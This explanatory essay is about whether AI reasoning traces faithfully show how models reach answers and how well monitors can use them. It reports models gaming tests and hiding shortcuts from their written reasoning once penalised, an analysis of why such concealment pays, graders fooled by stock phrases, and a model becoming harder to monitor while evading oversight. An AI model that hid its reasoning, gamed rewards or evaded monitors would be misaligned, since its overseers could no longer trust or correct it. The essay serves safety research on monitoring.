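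A trace can also cause an answer that the model later explains differently. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasons for leaving something out into models' traces, for example that the model should avoid naming Einstein because pseudo-scientific groups had adopted his name. Other reasons were extreme, such as hatred of humans. The inserted text changed the outputs, but the models didn't disclose its influence. So even when a trace is faithful, asking the model to explain its answer is a poor substitute for reading the trace.

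### What happened when a penalty reached the reasoning

Developers could try to fix bad reasoning by penalising it. Google did this by accident in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty meant to discourage shortcuts, such as gaming a test instead of doing the task, also applied to the model's written reasoning. The *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, October 2026) describes the result. It accompanied the post *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026).

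*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage reporting that open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related wording, fell by 61% during training, while features of solutions that usually go with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run after Google had excluded the reasoning from the penalty's input, the frequency of the wording stayed roughly constant. A reader who relied on the model's reasoning text would have concluded that it was cheating much less, although it was probably cheating more.

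A made-up example shows why training has this effect. Suppose a shortcut raises the chance of passing an automatic check from 30% to 90%. Passing adds 1 to the reward, and mentioning the shortcut subtracts 0.5. The average reward is then 0.3 for honest work, 0.4 for using the shortcut and mentioning it, and 0.9 for using it without mentioning it. The penalty makes using the shortcut openly less attractive, but the model still gets the most reward by using it without mentioning it. Only a penalty for using the shortcut, whether or not the model mentions it, can make honest work the better choice.

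This was one small run, which Google analysed afterwards. Wording about shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model mentioned at all fell only from 88.8% to 63.6%, because it often still mentioned them in fewer or different words. Models can also become silent about shortcuts without such a penalty. According to Young, when Anthropic's researchers used reinforcement learning that led models to exploit hints for reward, the models mentioned this in their reasoning traces less than 2% of the time.

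The same incentive arises when training rewards human-looking reasoning. If a grader gives credit for "let me check this", the easiest way to get the credit is to write the phrase. A reward for naming subgoals can likewise produce headings above work the model has already done, as happened when one model solved a problem under its first heading and then filled in the other four. Process supervision by a careful judge is less vulnerable to this problem, because an unexplained jump to the answer may look wrong even if the text never mentions a shortcut. But the judge sees only what the model writes, so rewarding the model for satisfying the judge can encourage it to fill the gap with convincing steps, whether or not it used them to reach the answer.

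Training that ignores the reasoning text can also make it less legible. In *Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (2026), training only for correct answers produced the least legible traces, 2.1 points below the untrained model on a scale scored by another model. Training for faithfulness alone raised legibility by 1.5 points. The method uses other models as "listeners" that try to work from the trace, and they can't get far with text that merely sounds thoughtful. The differences are small, but they suggest that developers can improve a trace by rewarding what it enables others to do.

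### How well people report their own reasoning

A model that learned to explain itself from people learned from explanations that are often unreliable. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected evidence that people often don't know what influenced them. One of their examples, an experiment by Norman Maier, closely resembles a hint test. Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When they were stuck, he brushed against a cord and set it swinging. Many soon thought of making a pendulum, but fewer than a third of them mentioned his hint, even under persistent questioning.

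In one of Nisbett and Wilson's studies, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of stockings laid out in a row. The pairs were identical, yet people picked the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people answer such questions from a general theory of what usually causes a choice, such as the quality of the fabric, so an onlooker could give the same answer.

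Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that the accuracy of people's reports about their own thinking depends on what they are asked to do. If people say aloud what they are already thinking as they work, the report is usually accurate, and speaking mainly slows them down. If they have to explain their reasons, they consider things they would otherwise have ignored, which can change how they solve the problem. Asking them afterwards is riskier still, because they may fill in what they have forgotten. Even a good think-aloud report omits whatever never reached the person's attention, such as how an expert instantly recognized a familiar chess position.

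By this standard, much of the reasoning in a model's training text is probably of the less reliable kind. People write textbook solutions, essays and forum answers after reaching a conclusion, often to convince a reader. A model trained to reproduce these explanations learns to give reasons that people accept, which is a different skill from reporting what caused its answer.

A reasoning model's trace has one advantage over explanations given afterward, because it comes before the final answer and can affect it. In that respect it is closer to thinking aloud. But people who thought aloud in Ericsson and Simon's studies were not rewarded for reaching the right answer in an approved style, whereas training selects a model's text for its results and sometimes for its tone.

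### Using a trace that may leave things out

A reviewer doesn't need a complete account of the computation. As Young notes, Baker and colleagues argued that a trace can be unfaithful in the strict sense and still be very informative about behaviour that matters for safety. Google's training run supports this argument. Before the penalty took effect, 88.8% of the shortcuts appeared in the traces, and many of them would be hard to spot from the finished work. On coding tasks, a monitor that reads the trace can catch far more cheating than one that sees only actions and outputs, even if the monitor is weaker than the model it checks.

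Suppose one solution in ten uses a shortcut, and honest solutions never mention one. If traces mention 88.8% of shortcuts, a solution whose trace looks clean still has a shortcut with probability

(0.1 × 0.112) / (0.1 × 0.112 + 0.9) = 1.2%.

With the later rate of 63.6%, the chance that a clean trace hides something is 3.9%. That is still below the 10% risk before reading the trace, but about three times the chance at the earlier rate. The calculation also shows why a mention is better evidence than its absence, since a clean trace only lowers the odds of cheating, while one that describes a plan to cheat gives the reviewer something to investigate.

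Traces are likely to be most informative on hard tasks. METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, describes work by Google DeepMind which found that traces are more faithful when the model needs them to complete the task. A model can name the capital of France without writing anything down, but it has to write out a calculation with forty intermediate results. The maze results are a reason not to rely too heavily on this finding, because those models needed the tokens but not their apparent meaning.

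A model hiding its reasoning would also have to control what it writes while still solving the problem. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good*, from March 2026, reports that reasoning models are bad at this and treats the limitation as a safeguard. This safeguard may not last. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has strong control over its reasoning, which nobody had noticed because the test for it didn't exist when Google released the model. The technology news site TNW (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra became harder to monitor than its predecessor when it tried to evade oversight.

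In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), about forty researchers from leading AI companies and safety groups called readable traces a "new and fragile opportunity". They asked developers to build standard tests of how well a monitor can use a model's traces, publish the results, and consider them alongside capability when deciding whether to train or release a model. Such tests would measure how often the monitor is wrong, which a reader can't estimate from how human the traces sound.
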